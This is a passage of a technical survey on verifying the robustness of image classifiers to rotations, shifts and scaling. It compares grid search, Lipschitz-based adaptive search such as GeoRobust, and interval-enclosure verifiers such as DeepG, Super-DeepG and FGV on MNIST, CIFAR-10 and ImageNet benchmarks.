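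Pairing the lists is exact if the software rounds the picture after each step. A tester could rotate the CIFAR-10 picture, round it to whole pixels and then shift it by up to 3 pixels each way, which gives about 4,200 × 49, or 206,000, pictures. The renderer that Engstrom and colleagues used applies the rotation and the shift together. If it rounded positions only at the end, many more pictures would be possible.

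Suppose the tester rotates by 2 degrees and shifts up by 0.4 pixels. Neither movement alone changes the rounded position of the pixel at (10, 0), because the rotation lifts it by 0.35 pixels and the shift by 0.4, and both round to 0. Together they lift it by 0.75, which rounds to 1. The centre pixel rises by 0.4 and the one at (−10, 0) by 0.05, so both round back to where they were. A rotation followed by a whole-pixel shift can't give this result, except possibly in a tie at a hinge angle, so the paired lists leave it out.

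There are very many of these extra pictures. At almost any fixed angle, the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture have different fractional positions, so they move to the next column at different shifts. Shifting the picture across a range of 6 pixels therefore produces about 6,100 different horizontal arrangements and as many vertical ones, or up to 38 million combinations at that one angle.

Ngo, Kenmochi and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial structure of rigid transformations in 2D digital images*, proved that the number of different combined rotations and shifts grows at most like N⁹. They also collected upper bounds for other families of movements. The last column follows from the exponents.

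| Movement | Growth with side length N | Effect of doubling N |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | N³ | × 8 |
| Rotation and scaling | N⁶ | × 64 |
| Rotation and shift | N⁹ | × 512 |
| Affine (adds scaling and slanting) | N¹⁸ | × 262,144 |
| Projective (adds perspective) | N²⁴ | × 16.8 million |

They also counted the rotations and shifts exactly for very small images. A 2-by-2 image has 1,033, a 3-by-3 image has 29,631, and a 9-by-9 image has 457,270,393. If the count keeps growing at this rate, a 32-by-32 image has about 40 trillion. A computer that classified a million pictures per second would need more than a year to check them all for a single image. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to Pei and colleagues' exhaustive search, saying that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters.

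### A complete list for one renderer

All these counts assume nearest-neighbour rendering. With bilinear rendering, every small turn can give a new image. Balunović, Baader and colleagues point out in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that enumeration works only in a restricted, discrete setting, and that bilinear rendering produces an uncountable set of images. This is a serious limitation because bilinear interpolation is the most common kind, according to Cohen and colleagues (2026), who treat calculating the resulting set of images exactly as out of reach.

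A computer can store only finitely many angles, so even a bilinear renderer has a finite number of inputs, but this does little to make enumeration practical. About 2.2 billion different 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between −30 and 30, and they cover only one parameter, the angle.

Rounding the finished picture to whole brightness levels also makes the set finite, but much larger than the nearest-neighbour set. Rotating a 224-by-224-pixel grey picture from −2 to 2 degrees moves an average pixel's sampling point by about 6 pixels. If brightness changes by 10 levels per pixel along that path, each pixel's value jumps about 60 times, which gives about 3 million jumps across the whole picture. The angles of these jumps depend on what the picture shows, so the tester has to recalculate them for each image, whereas with nearest-neighbour rendering one list of angles works for every picture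 of the same size.

Nouvel and Rémila note that even that list is valid only for one rounding rule and one centre of rotation. An image proved safe with one renderer can therefore fail with another, as happened with a vision transformer that Michaeli and Soudry built to ignore whole-pixel shifts. With nearest-neighbour rendering, their whole-pixel grid includes every distinct shifted picture in its range, so an image that passes it is proved safe for that renderer. Some of the images that passed still failed at half-pixel shifts with a different renderer.

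## The view that a grid needs a bound on how fast the output changes

Bilinear rendering produces too many transformed pictures to list, but a test at one angle can still show that the classifier is right at nearby angles. For example, if the margin is 2 at 10 degrees and changes by at most 0.5 per degree (its Lipschitz constant), the classifier is right at every angle between 6 and 14 degrees. A grid therefore proves an image safe if its points are close enough together for these intervals to cover the whole range. Without a limit on how fast the margin changes, even a very fine grid proves nothing about the settings between its points.

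### How fine the grid has to be

Suppose the margin m changes by at most L per degree and the grid angles θ₁, θ₂, … are h degrees apart. Every angle θ in the range lies within h/2 of a grid angle, so the margin there is at most Lh/2 lower than at that grid angle:

$$m(\theta) \;\ge\; \min_i m(\theta_i) - \frac{Lh}{2}.$$

If the lowest margin on the grid is above Lh/2, the whole range is safe.

A tester who looks at neighbouring grid points in pairs can do better. Let their margins be a and b. At a distance t from the first point, the margin is at least a − Lt, and working back from the second point it is at least b − L(h − t). The higher of these two limits applies, and it is lowest where the two lines cross, which gives

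$$m(\theta) \;\ge\; \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{Lh}{2}.$$

With L = 0.5, h = 0.8, a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the simple rule cannot show that the stretch is safe, because it requires the lowest margin to be above 0.2 and a is only 0.1. The sharper bound is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, which is positive, so the stretch is safe. Durand and colleagues apply the same formula to pixel values instead of the margin, adapted to bound a maximum rather than a minimum.

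Suppose the lowest margin on the grid is 0.1, L is 0.5 per degree and the range runs from −30 to 30 degrees. The spacing then has to be below 0.4 degrees, which takes about 150 points, roughly five times the 31 on the usual grid. At the usual spacing of 2 degrees, the lowest margin would have to be above 0.5. A lowest margin of 0.01 would require about 1,500 points, and no finite grid is enough for an image whose margin reaches zero.

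### What each added parameter costs

When several parameters vary, their possible errors add up. With n parameters, limits L₁ to Lₙ and spacings h₁ to hₙ, the margin between grid points can be lower than at the nearest grid point by up to

$$\frac{L_1h_1 + L_2h_2 + \dots + L_nh_n}{2}.$$

Suppose there are three parameters like the angle in the example, each with a range of 60 units and a limit of 0.5 per unit. Splitting the allowed error of 0.1 equally among them requires each spacing to be below 0.133, so each parameter needs about 450 values instead of 150. The full grid has 450³ points, or about 91 million. A computer that classifies a million images per second would take a minute and a half for one image and ten and a half days for the CIFAR-10 test set. With six such parameters, each would need about 900 values, and one image would take almost 17,000 years.

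No method can avoid this growth for functions about which the tester knows only a Lipschitz constant. *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming* (Nemirovski, 1994) explains the standard way to measure this difficulty, which comes from complexity theory. A method may evaluate the function at any point, and the complexity of a family of functions is the number of evaluations that the best method needs on the function in the family that is hardest for it.

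Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, gives the answer for Lipschitz functions. Rescale the parameters so that each runs from 0 to 1, and let L be the most the function can change per unit when all of them move together. Finding the minimum to within ε then takes at least

$$N(\varepsilon) \ge \left(\frac{L}{2\varepsilon}\right)^n$$

evaluations in the worst case. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), whose *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* refines this result, credit it to Theorem 1.1.2 of a 2003 work by Nesterov.

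The proof uses an imaginary opponent who makes up the function as the search goes along. It divides the parameter space into pⁿ small boxes, and the opponent answers 0 at every point the method tries. If the method stops after fewer than pⁿ tries, at least one box contains no tested point. The function could dip to −L/2p in the middle of that box, and every answer so far would still be correct. In the three-parameter example, L is 90 on the rescaled parameters and ε is 0.1, so the formula gives (90/0.2)³, the same 91 million. A tester who also uses the separate limit for each parameter could use fewer points by arranging them differently, but would still need at least 20 million.

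Knowing the function's slope at each point doesn't help either, because the opponent can make the function flat wherever the method looks. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) proves this. If the slope can change only gradually, the exponent in the formula halves, but bilinear rendering has corners where the slope jumps, so a tester can't rely on this. A function with a single valley would be much easier to search. Nemirovski shows that repeated halving finds the lowest point of such a function of one variable to accuracy ε in about log₂(V/ε) steps, where V is the range of its values. For a range of 10 and an accuracy of 0.1, that is seven steps. But margins don't have this shape, as the many peaks in the plots by Engstrom and colleagues show.

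### Putting the tests where the margin is low

The lower bound describes the worst-case function, and most images are easier to check. With L = 0.5, a margin of 2 at a tested angle rules out failures within 4 degrees on either side, while a margin of 0.1 rules them out only within 0.2 degrees. An even grid uses the finer spacing everywhere, though only the angles with small margins need it.

Piyavskii and Shubert each published a method in 1972 that avoids this waste when the tester knows L. After every test, the method calculates the lowest margin that the results so far still allow, and tests next at the angle where that minimum lies. Take an illustrative range from 0 to 8 degrees with L = 0.5:

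| Test | Angle | Margin found | Lowest margin still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 2.0 | −2.0, at 8° |
| 2 | 8° | 1.6 | −0.2, at 4.4° |
| 3 | 4.4° | 1.0 | 0.4, at 3.2° and 5.6° |

Three tests prove the whole stretch safe, whereas an even spacing of 0.4 degrees would have taken 21. If the third test had found a negative margin, the search would have stopped there, having found a real failure.

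*Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) reports earlier work showing that no method has a better worst case. The drawback is the computation needed to choose the next point. With one parameter the tester only compares neighbouring pairs, but with several the lowest possible margin depends on many overlapping cones, and the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Methods that divide the space into boxes avoid most of this computation, but their bounds are looser.

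How much adaptive testing saves depends on the image. Bachoc and colleagues proved that the number of tests needed to find a function's best value and certify it is nearly proportional to an integral over the parameter space:

$$\int \frac{dx}{\big(\max f - f(x) + \varepsilon\big)^n}.$$

Settings with values close to the best contribute far more to this integral than settings with values far from it. A constant function is the extreme case. Any single test finds its best value, but certifying that value takes a full grid, because a narrow bump could be anywhere. A robustness proof only has to show that the margin stays above zero, so a constant margin of 2 takes few tests to prove, while a constant margin of 0.1 takes all 150.

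The advantage also shrinks as parameters are added. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024), in *LIPO+*, proved that a related family of adaptive methods turns into random search as the number of parameters grows, and checked the proof by computer.

### Searching without knowing the constant

In practice the tester rarely knows L. DIRECT, a search method from 1993, does not need it because it considers every possible value at once. As Jones and Martins (2020) describe in *The DIRECT algorithm*, the method rescales the parameter space to a cube with sides of length 1 and evaluates the function at the centre. It then tests two more points along each direction, each a third of a side from the centre, and cuts the cube into boxes so that each tested point is the centre of one. It orders the cuts so that the points with the best results get the largest boxes.

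The next step is to choose which boxes to cut again. If the function can change by at most K per unit of distance, it can't go lower inside a box than the value at the centre minus K times the box's size, measured from the centre to the farthest point. A small K favours boxes with a low value at the centre, and a large K favours big boxes with more unexplored space. DIRECT selects every box that would come out lowest for some positive K, provided the possible improvement isn't negligible. An illustrative example with three boxes shows the effect:

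| Box | Size | Margin at centre | Lowest possible if K = 1 | Lowest possible if K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1.2 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| B | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

Box B is lowest when K is below 2.1, and box A is lowest when K is above 2.1, so DIRECT cuts both. Box C is never lowest, because box B is the same size and has a lower margin.

DIRECT cuts at least one of the largest boxes in every round, so the boxes eventually become as small as one likes and the search gets arbitrarily close to the true minimum of any continuous function. Jones and Martins report that it usually performs well with up to six parameters, and that it tends to find the right region quickly but takes a long time to refine the answer. Slow refinement matters little in a search for failures. A more serious problem is that the tester can't tell when the search is close enough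 to the minimum to stop. Getting there may take a very large number of tests, and without L the tester can't calculate how many.

### GeoRobust, step by step

Wang and colleagues adapted DIRECT to image transformations in a tool called GeoRobust, which needs only the classifier's scores. It searches for the combination of rotation, shift and scaling that gives the lowest margin. Their ImageNet benchmark used four parameters: an angle of up to 20 degrees in either direction, horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in either direction, and a scale from 0.9 to 1.1.

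GeoRobust first tests the untouched image, which is at the centre of the cube. Each of the next eight tests raises or lowers one parameter by a third of its range (13.3 degrees for the angle, 14.9 pixels for each shift, or about 0.067 for the scale). GeoRobust cuts the cube around these nine points as DIRECT would, then chooses boxes, tests new points inside them and cuts again. Later cuts divide only the longest sides of a box, always into thirds.

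GeoRobust differs from DIRECT mainly in how many boxes it cuts in each round. DIRECT cuts the best box of a given size, because it is designed for problems where every evaluation takes a long time. A graphics processor can classify a batch of pictures almost as fast as a single one, so GeoRobust cuts up to α boxes of each size. It ranks them by how wide a range of K would make each box the lowest, and it can include a box that DIRECT wouldn't choose until a few rounds later. The benchmark used α = 2.

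The tester sets three limits: the number of rounds T, the number of tests, and the depth D, which is how often the search may cut any one side into thirds. The benchmark allowed 150 rounds, 3,000 tests and a depth of 6. For n parameters, Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds the lowest margin found is above the true minimum by less than

$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n},$$

where K is the margin's Lipschitz constant on the rescaled cube. The argument is that every round cuts at least one box, so after enough rounds no large box remains, and the margin can't drop far inside a small one.

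This guarantee is weak at the benchmark's settings. For T = 150 and n = 4, the factor (T + 1)^(−1/n) is 0.285. If each parameter could change the margin by up to 30 across its range, as in the illustrative example, K would be 120 and the true minimum could lie up to 34 below the lowest margin found. The guarantee is also weaker than a plain grid's. In the three-parameter example, reducing the error to 0.1 would take (90/0.1)³, or 729 million, rounds, compared with 91 million grid points.

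If the search runs until it has cut every side D times, it makes 3^(nD) tests and becomes an ordinary grid. With four parameters and a depth of 6, that means 729 values per parameter and 282 billion tests. The searches in the benchmark stopped after roughly 800 to 1,700 tests on average. A uniform grid with 1,400 points in four dimensions has about six values per parameter. Cutting every side twice would produce 6,561 boxes, more than twice the allowed number of tests. At the end of a search, at least one box therefore still covers a third of some parameter's range, such as 13 degrees of rotation or 15 pixels of shift.

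### What "verified" rests on

Any failure that GeoRobust finds is real, but its claim to verify images is much weaker. Wang and colleagues count an image as verified if an estimated lower limit on its margin is above zero. The estimate takes the lowest margin found and subtracts the largest slope observed so far, multiplied by half the sum of the sides of the box around that point:

$$\text{estimated limit} = m(c) - \hat K \cdot \tfrac12\,(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n).$$

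Here c is the best point found, d₁ to dₙ are the side lengths of its box in the original units, and K̂ is the largest slope between a box's centre and the new points tested inside it.

The slope observed between two tests can underestimate the function's steepest slope but never overestimate it, because it is an average over the interval. Suppose the margin is 2 at −13.3, 0 and 13.3 degrees. The observed slope is zero, yet the margin could fall to −1 at 7 degrees and return to 2 by 13.3 without ever changing faster than 0.5 per degree. More tests make such a dip less likely but can't rule it out. Bouttier and colleagues point out that without a numerical limit on the function's steepness known in advance, no method can stop by itself and guarantee a chosen accuracy, because a tall, narrow spike could always fit between its tests.

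Multiplying the observed slope by a safety factor is a common remedy. Jones and Martins note that such methods are slow if the factor is too high and may miss the minimum if it is too low. The tests can't show which factor is high enough, so the result is still an estimate.

Even if K̂ were correct, the formula would have another gap, because it covers only the box around the best point. Suppose only the angle varies and K̂ is 0.5 per degree. If the best box is 1.5 degrees wide and has a margin of 0.5 at its centre, the estimated limit is about 0.1 and the image counts as verified. But if another box is 13.3 degrees wide and has a margin of 0.8 at its centre, the margin inside it could fall to −2.5 at the same slope. A proof would have to check every box. Wang and colleagues do state the condition that the best box must contain the true minimum, but the search cannot confirm that it does.

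### The benchmark of 18 ImageNet classifiers

Wang and colleagues ran GeoRobust on 18 classifiers, all now several years old. The table shows ten of them. The attack column gives the percentage of images on which GeoRobust found no failure.

| Classifier | Untouched images | Under attack | "Verified" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 64.4 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet50 | 78.4 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 22.9 |
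| Wide ResNet50 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 40.0 | 9.4 |
| ResNet101 | 80.0 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 6.0 |
| ResNet152 | 79.4 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 7.6 |
| Mixer | 72.2 | 27.2 | 23.4 | 3.8 |
| Swin | 80.2 | 34.6 | 13.2 | 21.4 |
| XCiT | 76.8 | 40.4 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| PiT | 79.4 | 36.6 | 20.0 | 16.6 |
| Large BEiT | 85.6 | 65.6 | 58.2 | 7.4 |

ResNet50's robust accuracy on these images is at most 54.0%. This includes the 22.9% of images for which the search found no failure but the estimated limit was below zero, which leaves them undecided by GeoRobust's own standard. Excluding them leaves 31.1%, but that is not a certified accuracy, so the network's robust accuracy could be even lower.

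The gap is below 10 points for 14 of the 18 classifiers and between 16 and 23 points for ResNet50, Swin, XCiT and PiT. A large gap means the observed slope was steep or the final box was large compared with the margin. The gap can also be small because the observed slope is far too low, so a small gap isn't evidence of accuracy.

ResNet50's lower figure may be a misprint or come from a different run. Nearly all the percentages in the benchmark are multiples of 0.2, as they would be for 500 test images, but the exact value for ResNet50 is 31.12%. The search also made only 805 tests per image on ResNet50, compared with about 1,280 or more on every other network.

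This matters for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that making a network deeper improves its robustness more than making it wider. In the "verified" column, going from ResNet50 to the deeper ResNet101 adds 17 points and going to Wide ResNet50 adds 9. Under attack, ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152 are within half a point of one another, and the wide network does slightly worse. Swin and Mixer also change places between the two columns. The attack figures are the safer basis for comparing these networks, although with 500 images each figure can move by about four points by chance. The attack figures do support the finding that the larger version of a vision transformer is more robust, with Large BEiT at 65.6% and the standard version at 56.4%.

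### Why proven constants are usually too large

A proven Lipschitz constant would remove the need to guess the slope, but a useful one is hard to prove for a large network. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Under a standard assumption, no efficient method can even approximate it well for every network, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). Researchers therefore prove upper bounds instead. Even a loose upper bound is safe to use in the spacing formula, but one that is ten times too high requires ten times as many points per parameter.

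The simplest upper bound is the product of the constants of the network's layers. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models with heavily rounded weights, calls this bound significantly loose. For example, suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer can double a distance, so the product is 4. Together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The error compounds with depth. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million, even if no input comes close to that rate of change.

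Treating the layers jointly gives tighter bounds. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) does this with semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices, and proves lower Lipschitz constants than the product of the layers' separate constants. The method needs a lot of computation for big classifiers because it uses large matrices that describe the whole network.

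One can judge how loose a proven bound is by searching for inputs where the network's output changes fast. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) does this for networks that process sequences, comparing a semidefinite bound with the steepest change among random pairs of inputs and with the result of an active search from five random starting points. The true constant lies between the search result and the proven bound. Like these search results, GeoRobust's observed slope can only be a lower limit on the constant. *Fitting Is Not Enough* treats a sampled value as the more practical measure of smoothness. A sampled value is reasonable for describing a model, but a proof of robustness needs the upper bound.

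All these constants limit how a network responds to changes in its input. To get a limit per degree of rotation, the tester also needs to know how fast the picture changes as it rotates. Wang and colleagues show that under bilinear rendering, a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most 1 for each pixel that its source position moves along a row or column. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this limits the change in the whole image to about 18 per degree, measured as the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs are smoother than this worst case, so they change more slowly.

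Even so, a proof with this limit is feasible for rotation alone if the network's layers are designed never to increase a distance, which makes its proven constant 1. The margin is a difference between two scores, so its constant is at most 1.41, and it can change by up to about 25 per degree. If the lowest margin is 0.1, a proof over a 60-degree range takes about 7,600 tests per image, roughly ten times the usual grid. Including the two shifts of up to 3 pixels raises the number to about a trillion.

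## The view that every interval of parameters must be bounded

A proof based on the network's Lipschitz constant takes a lot of computation because the constant must hold for every picture the network could receive, while the tester cares only about rotated versions of one picture. The tester can instead take an interval of angles, work out what the picture can look like at any angle within it, and prove that the network classifies all of those pictures correctly.

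*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the gaps in a grid search that a proof covering every interval closes. An attacker who tries a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees could still miss a failure between 30 and 30.00009 degrees.

The proof has three steps. The tester first splits the parameter range into intervals, for instance sixty intervals of 1 degree. For each interval, the tester then calculates an *enclosure*, a set that contains every picture the renderer can produce there and usually many others. Finally, a program called a verifier calculates limits on the network's scores over the whole enclosure. If y is the correct class, the network is right throughout the interval when

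$$\min_{k \neq y}\left(\underline{F_y} - \overline{F_k}\right) > 0,$$

where the underlined score is the lowest the correct class can get and the overlined score is the highest that class k can get. An image counts towards certified accuracy if this holds in all sixty intervals.

The simplest verifier uses interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every pixel and neuron. If a neuron calculates 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Better verifiers also track how the values depend on one another.

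### Why separate pixel ranges are too loose

The simplest enclosure gives each pixel its own range. For example, suppose an image shows a white vertical line, one pixel wide, on a black background, with brightness from 0 to 1. In the row ten pixels above the centre, a rotation of 5.7 degrees moves the line sideways by one pixel. Under bilinear rendering, pixel A, which the line covers before the rotation, fades from 1 to 0 while its neighbour B brightens from 0 to 1. At every angle in between, their values add up to almost exactly 1.

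Suppose a network recognises the line by adding these two pixels, with a margin of A + B − 0.5. The true margin is about 0.5 across the interval. But the separate ranges allow A and B to be 0 at the same time, which leaves a hole in the line. No rotation in the interval produces this image, yet the enclosure includes it. Its margin is −0.5, so the proof fails.

Splitting the interval helps because each pixel then varies less within a piece. A *linear relaxation* helps more. It encloses each pixel between two linear functions of the parameter, so the bounds capture that B rises as A falls. In this example the pixels are almost exactly linear, so one interval is enough.

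| Number of intervals | Lowest margin with separate ranges | Lowest margin with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The ranges can also be too wide. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022, a different team from the one that reused the 775-point grid) gives the example of a three-by-three-pixel image that may grow or shrink by 2%. One edge pixel has the value 0.50 and its inner neighbour 0.49. Scaling can only blend these two values with each other or with the black outside the frame, so the result never exceeds 0.50. Interval arithmetic nevertheless gives a range from 0.49 to 0.51, because it allows a weight of 1.00 on the first value and 0.02 on the second at the same time, although the real weights never add up to more than 1.

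Small excesses like this build up over the steps of a transformation. Balunović and colleagues measured the effect by comparing three kinds of bounds, for shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel and for scaling by up to 4%. With separate ranges, the verifier proved 0% of the images safe in both cases. With linear bounds calculated for each arithmetic step in turn, it proved 14% safe for shifts and 23% for scaling. With linear bounds for the transformation as a whole, it proved 90% safe for shifts and 75% for scaling.

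### How DeepG encloses a pixel

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues built in 2019, computes the bounds for the whole transformation. They illustrate it with one pixel of a handwritten digit rotated by up to 45 degrees. DeepG first computes the pixel's value at a few random angles. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the line that stays at or below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap. That line is 1.07 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle in radians.

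| Angle (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| First line | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Shifted line | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The first line is a valid lower bound at the five samples, but not everywhere. At an angle of 0 its height is 1.07, and no pixel can be brighter than 1. DeepG therefore searches for the largest amount by which the line exceeds the pixel's true value, using a Lipschitz constant to bound how much this excess can change between the points it tries. Here it finds 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by 0.1 gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is below the pixel's value at every angle in the interval. DeepG finds an upper line in the same way, and does this for every pixel.

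This is a grid search plus a correction for what lies between its points, applied to the pixels instead of the network's output. Super-DeepG, the 2026 version by Cohen and colleagues, makes the grid explicit. It divides an interval of width w into N equal cells and calculates r, the pixel's value minus the first line, at the centre of each cell. It then moves the line by

$$\delta = \min_i r(\theta_i) - \frac{Lw}{2N}.$$

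The last term is the Lh/2 from the rule for grids of margins, because the cells are h = w/N wide.

The correction is practical here because L describes one pixel under a known rendering formula, and a tight limit is much easier to prove for that than for a whole network. In one of Cohen and colleagues' MNIST tests, no pixel changed by more than about 0.5 per degree. With 247 cells per degree, the allowance for the space between the centres is about 0.001, or a quarter of a brightness level. A range of 60 degrees then needs 14,820 renderings, but the verifier analyses the network only 60 times.

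DeepG works well with fairly few samples and a moderately small search tolerance. Balunović and colleagues tested it on rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5%. With 100 samples, reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the proved share from 54.8% to 96.5%. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 raised it only to 98.2%.

### What DeepG could prove

Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on small convolutional networks they had trained on randomly transformed images and on pixel attacks. They also attacked every image with 100 random transformations. Their percentages exclude images that the network misclassifies before any transformation, so they are higher than certified accuracy. The table converts them into counts out of 100 test images.

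| Transformation | Correct when untouched | Failures found | Proved with separate ranges | Proved with DeepG | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation up to 30° | 98 | 0 | 7 | 86 | 12 |
| MNIST: shifts up to 2 pixels | 100 | 1 | 0 | 77 | 22 |
| MNIST: 5° rotation, 5% scaling, brightness and contrast | 100 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation up to 10° | 74 | 8 | 21 | 65 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: 2° rotation, 2% shear | 72 | 4 | 0 | 39 | 29 |

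For rotations of the 100 CIFAR-10 images, the two bounds show that the network's robust accuracy is either 65% or 66%. For the combined changes to the digits, it could be anywhere from 34% to 100%. Combining several transformations leaves more images undecided even when each movement is small, partly because splitting every parameter finely is impractical.

### Other enclosures

Mohapatra and colleagues' tool, Semantify-NN, treats the transformation as extra layers at the front of the network. A change of hue shows how this works. If hue runs from 0 to 6 around the colour wheel, the red component of a fully saturated colour stays at 1 up to hue 1, falls to 0 at hue 2, stays there until hue 4 and climbs back to 1 at hue 5. This can be written as

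$$R(h) = 1 - \sigma(h-1) + \sigma(h-2) + \sigma(h-4) - \sigma(h-5),$$

where σ replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Most of the networks in these tests use the same operation inside their layers, so existing verifiers can handle it. The verifier's input also shrinks from thousands of pixels to one number, the change in hue. Mohapatra and colleagues report that this proved ranges of settings 100 to 1,000 times as large as those from treating the pixels as independent, and that splitting the input increased them by a further 100% to 300%.

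The approach suits colour changes better than rotations. A rotation with bilinear rendering involves sines, cosines and products, and the verifier has to bound each separately. Cohen and colleagues attribute Semantify-NN's loose bounds to this, and the comparison of step-by-step bounds with DeepG's is consistent with their explanation.

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, used more lines per pixel. When a bright stripe sweeps across a pixel, the pixel's value rises to a peak and falls again. A single line above the peak leaves a large gap on at least one side, while two lines can follow both slopes. In general, their enclosure is

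$$\max_j\,(a_j\theta + b_j) \;\le\; p(\theta) \;\le\; \min_j\,(c_j\theta + d_j),$$

with two lines on each side in the main tests. They fitted and shifted the lines much as DeepG does, then passed them to VENUS, a verifier that tracks whether each neuron is switched on or off instead of approximating it.

The extra lines helped most when a single enclosure covered the whole range. For a convolutional digit network under rotations of up to 10 degrees, they raised the share of 50 images proved robust from 20% to 48%. For small shifts, the share rose from 0% to 32%. When the range was split, changing the verifier mattered more. On the CIFAR-10 test of rotation and shear, DeepG proved 54.2% of the correctly classified images robust, while VENUS proved 65.0% with one line on each side and 66.0% with two.

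### Narrow intervals or tight bounds

Batten and colleagues prefer tight bounds to narrow intervals because each additional interval requires another run of the verifier. Later results favour narrow intervals, at least when only one parameter varies. On the MNIST rotation test with 6-degree intervals, Super-DeepG proved 86 images robust, while the piecewise bounds had proved 91. With 1-degree intervals and one line on each side, Super-DeepG proved all 98 images that the network classifies correctly when upright. The network's robust accuracy on those 100 images is therefore exactly 98% for this renderer and range.

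Super-DeepG can use more intervals because it avoids DeepG's slowest steps. At least one of the best lines under a set of samples always passes through two of them, as the first line in the example does at 0.1 and 0.7 radians. Super-DeepG therefore tries lines through the samples and keeps the best, for all pixels at once on a graphics processor. Using more than ten samples per interval brought no real gain. Cohen and colleagues measured a speed-up of up to 526 times over DeepG, partly because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

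Yang and colleagues took interval splitting much further with their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV). It returns to separate ranges for each pixel, which are looser, and compensates by using very narrow intervals. Each pixel's source location and the weights given to its neighbours depend on the angle and the image size but not on the picture, so FGV calculates the weights once per interval and reuses them for every image in a batch. It also skips zero weights, which typically make up more than 99% of the total. In their tests, FGV was between 60 and 42,600 times as fast as DeepG, with the largest gain on rotated digits and the smallest on a combination of four changes to CIFAR-10 pictures.

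This speed makes it possible to use the verifier during training, which Yang and colleagues call certified geometric training. For each batch, the program picks a random setting θ and a small interval around it. It then minimises

$$\kappa\,\ell(\theta) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell_{\text{worst}}(\theta-\nu,\,\theta+\nu),$$

where the first term is the ordinary error at θ and the second is the error for the worst scores that the verifier allows anywhere in the interval. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, so the network first learns the task and then learns to be easy to verify. Over many batches, the random intervals cover the whole range.

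The trained networks gave much better results on digits. For combined rotation, scaling, brightness and contrast changes, FGV proved 92.6% of images robust on a specially trained network, compared with 34% for DeepG on its own network. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, FGV proved 65% of the 100 images DeepG was tested on, and its network's accuracy on unmodified images was 80.5%, compared with 71.2% for DeepG's.

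The intervals needed for this can be very narrow. On the specially trained CIFAR-10 network, FGV used 100,000 intervals per image, each 0.0002 degrees wide. Super-DeepG reached the same certified accuracy, about 63%, with 1,600.

On a network without this training, the loose enclosures did much worse. Cohen and colleagues ran both methods on the CIFAR-10 network from the DeepG tests:

| Method | Interval width | Number of intervals | Proved |
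|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 10,000 | 6% |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 100,000 | 19% |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 1,000,000 | 23% |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 10,000,000 | 23% |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 20 | 65% |

Loose bounds don't fully explain why FGV stops at 23%. In exact arithmetic, an enclosure shrinks to a single picture as its interval narrows, so the share of pictures proved robust should keep rising towards robust accuracy, which is at least 65% here. Rounding may be part of the cause, or the two programs may render the pictures slightly differently.

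Splitting also takes much more computation when several parameters vary. Super-DeepG's shift test covered shifts of up to 1 pixel in each direction with boxes 0.2 pixels wide, or 10 × 10 = 100 boxes. With the same 0.2-pixel boxes and 1-degree intervals, the running example of shifts and rotations would need 30 × 30 × 60 = 54,000 boxes per image. That is about 70 times the number of points in the usual grid, and each box would require a proof, while each grid point requires only a single test. The combined tests in these papers cover much smaller ranges.

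### Camera motion and moving objects

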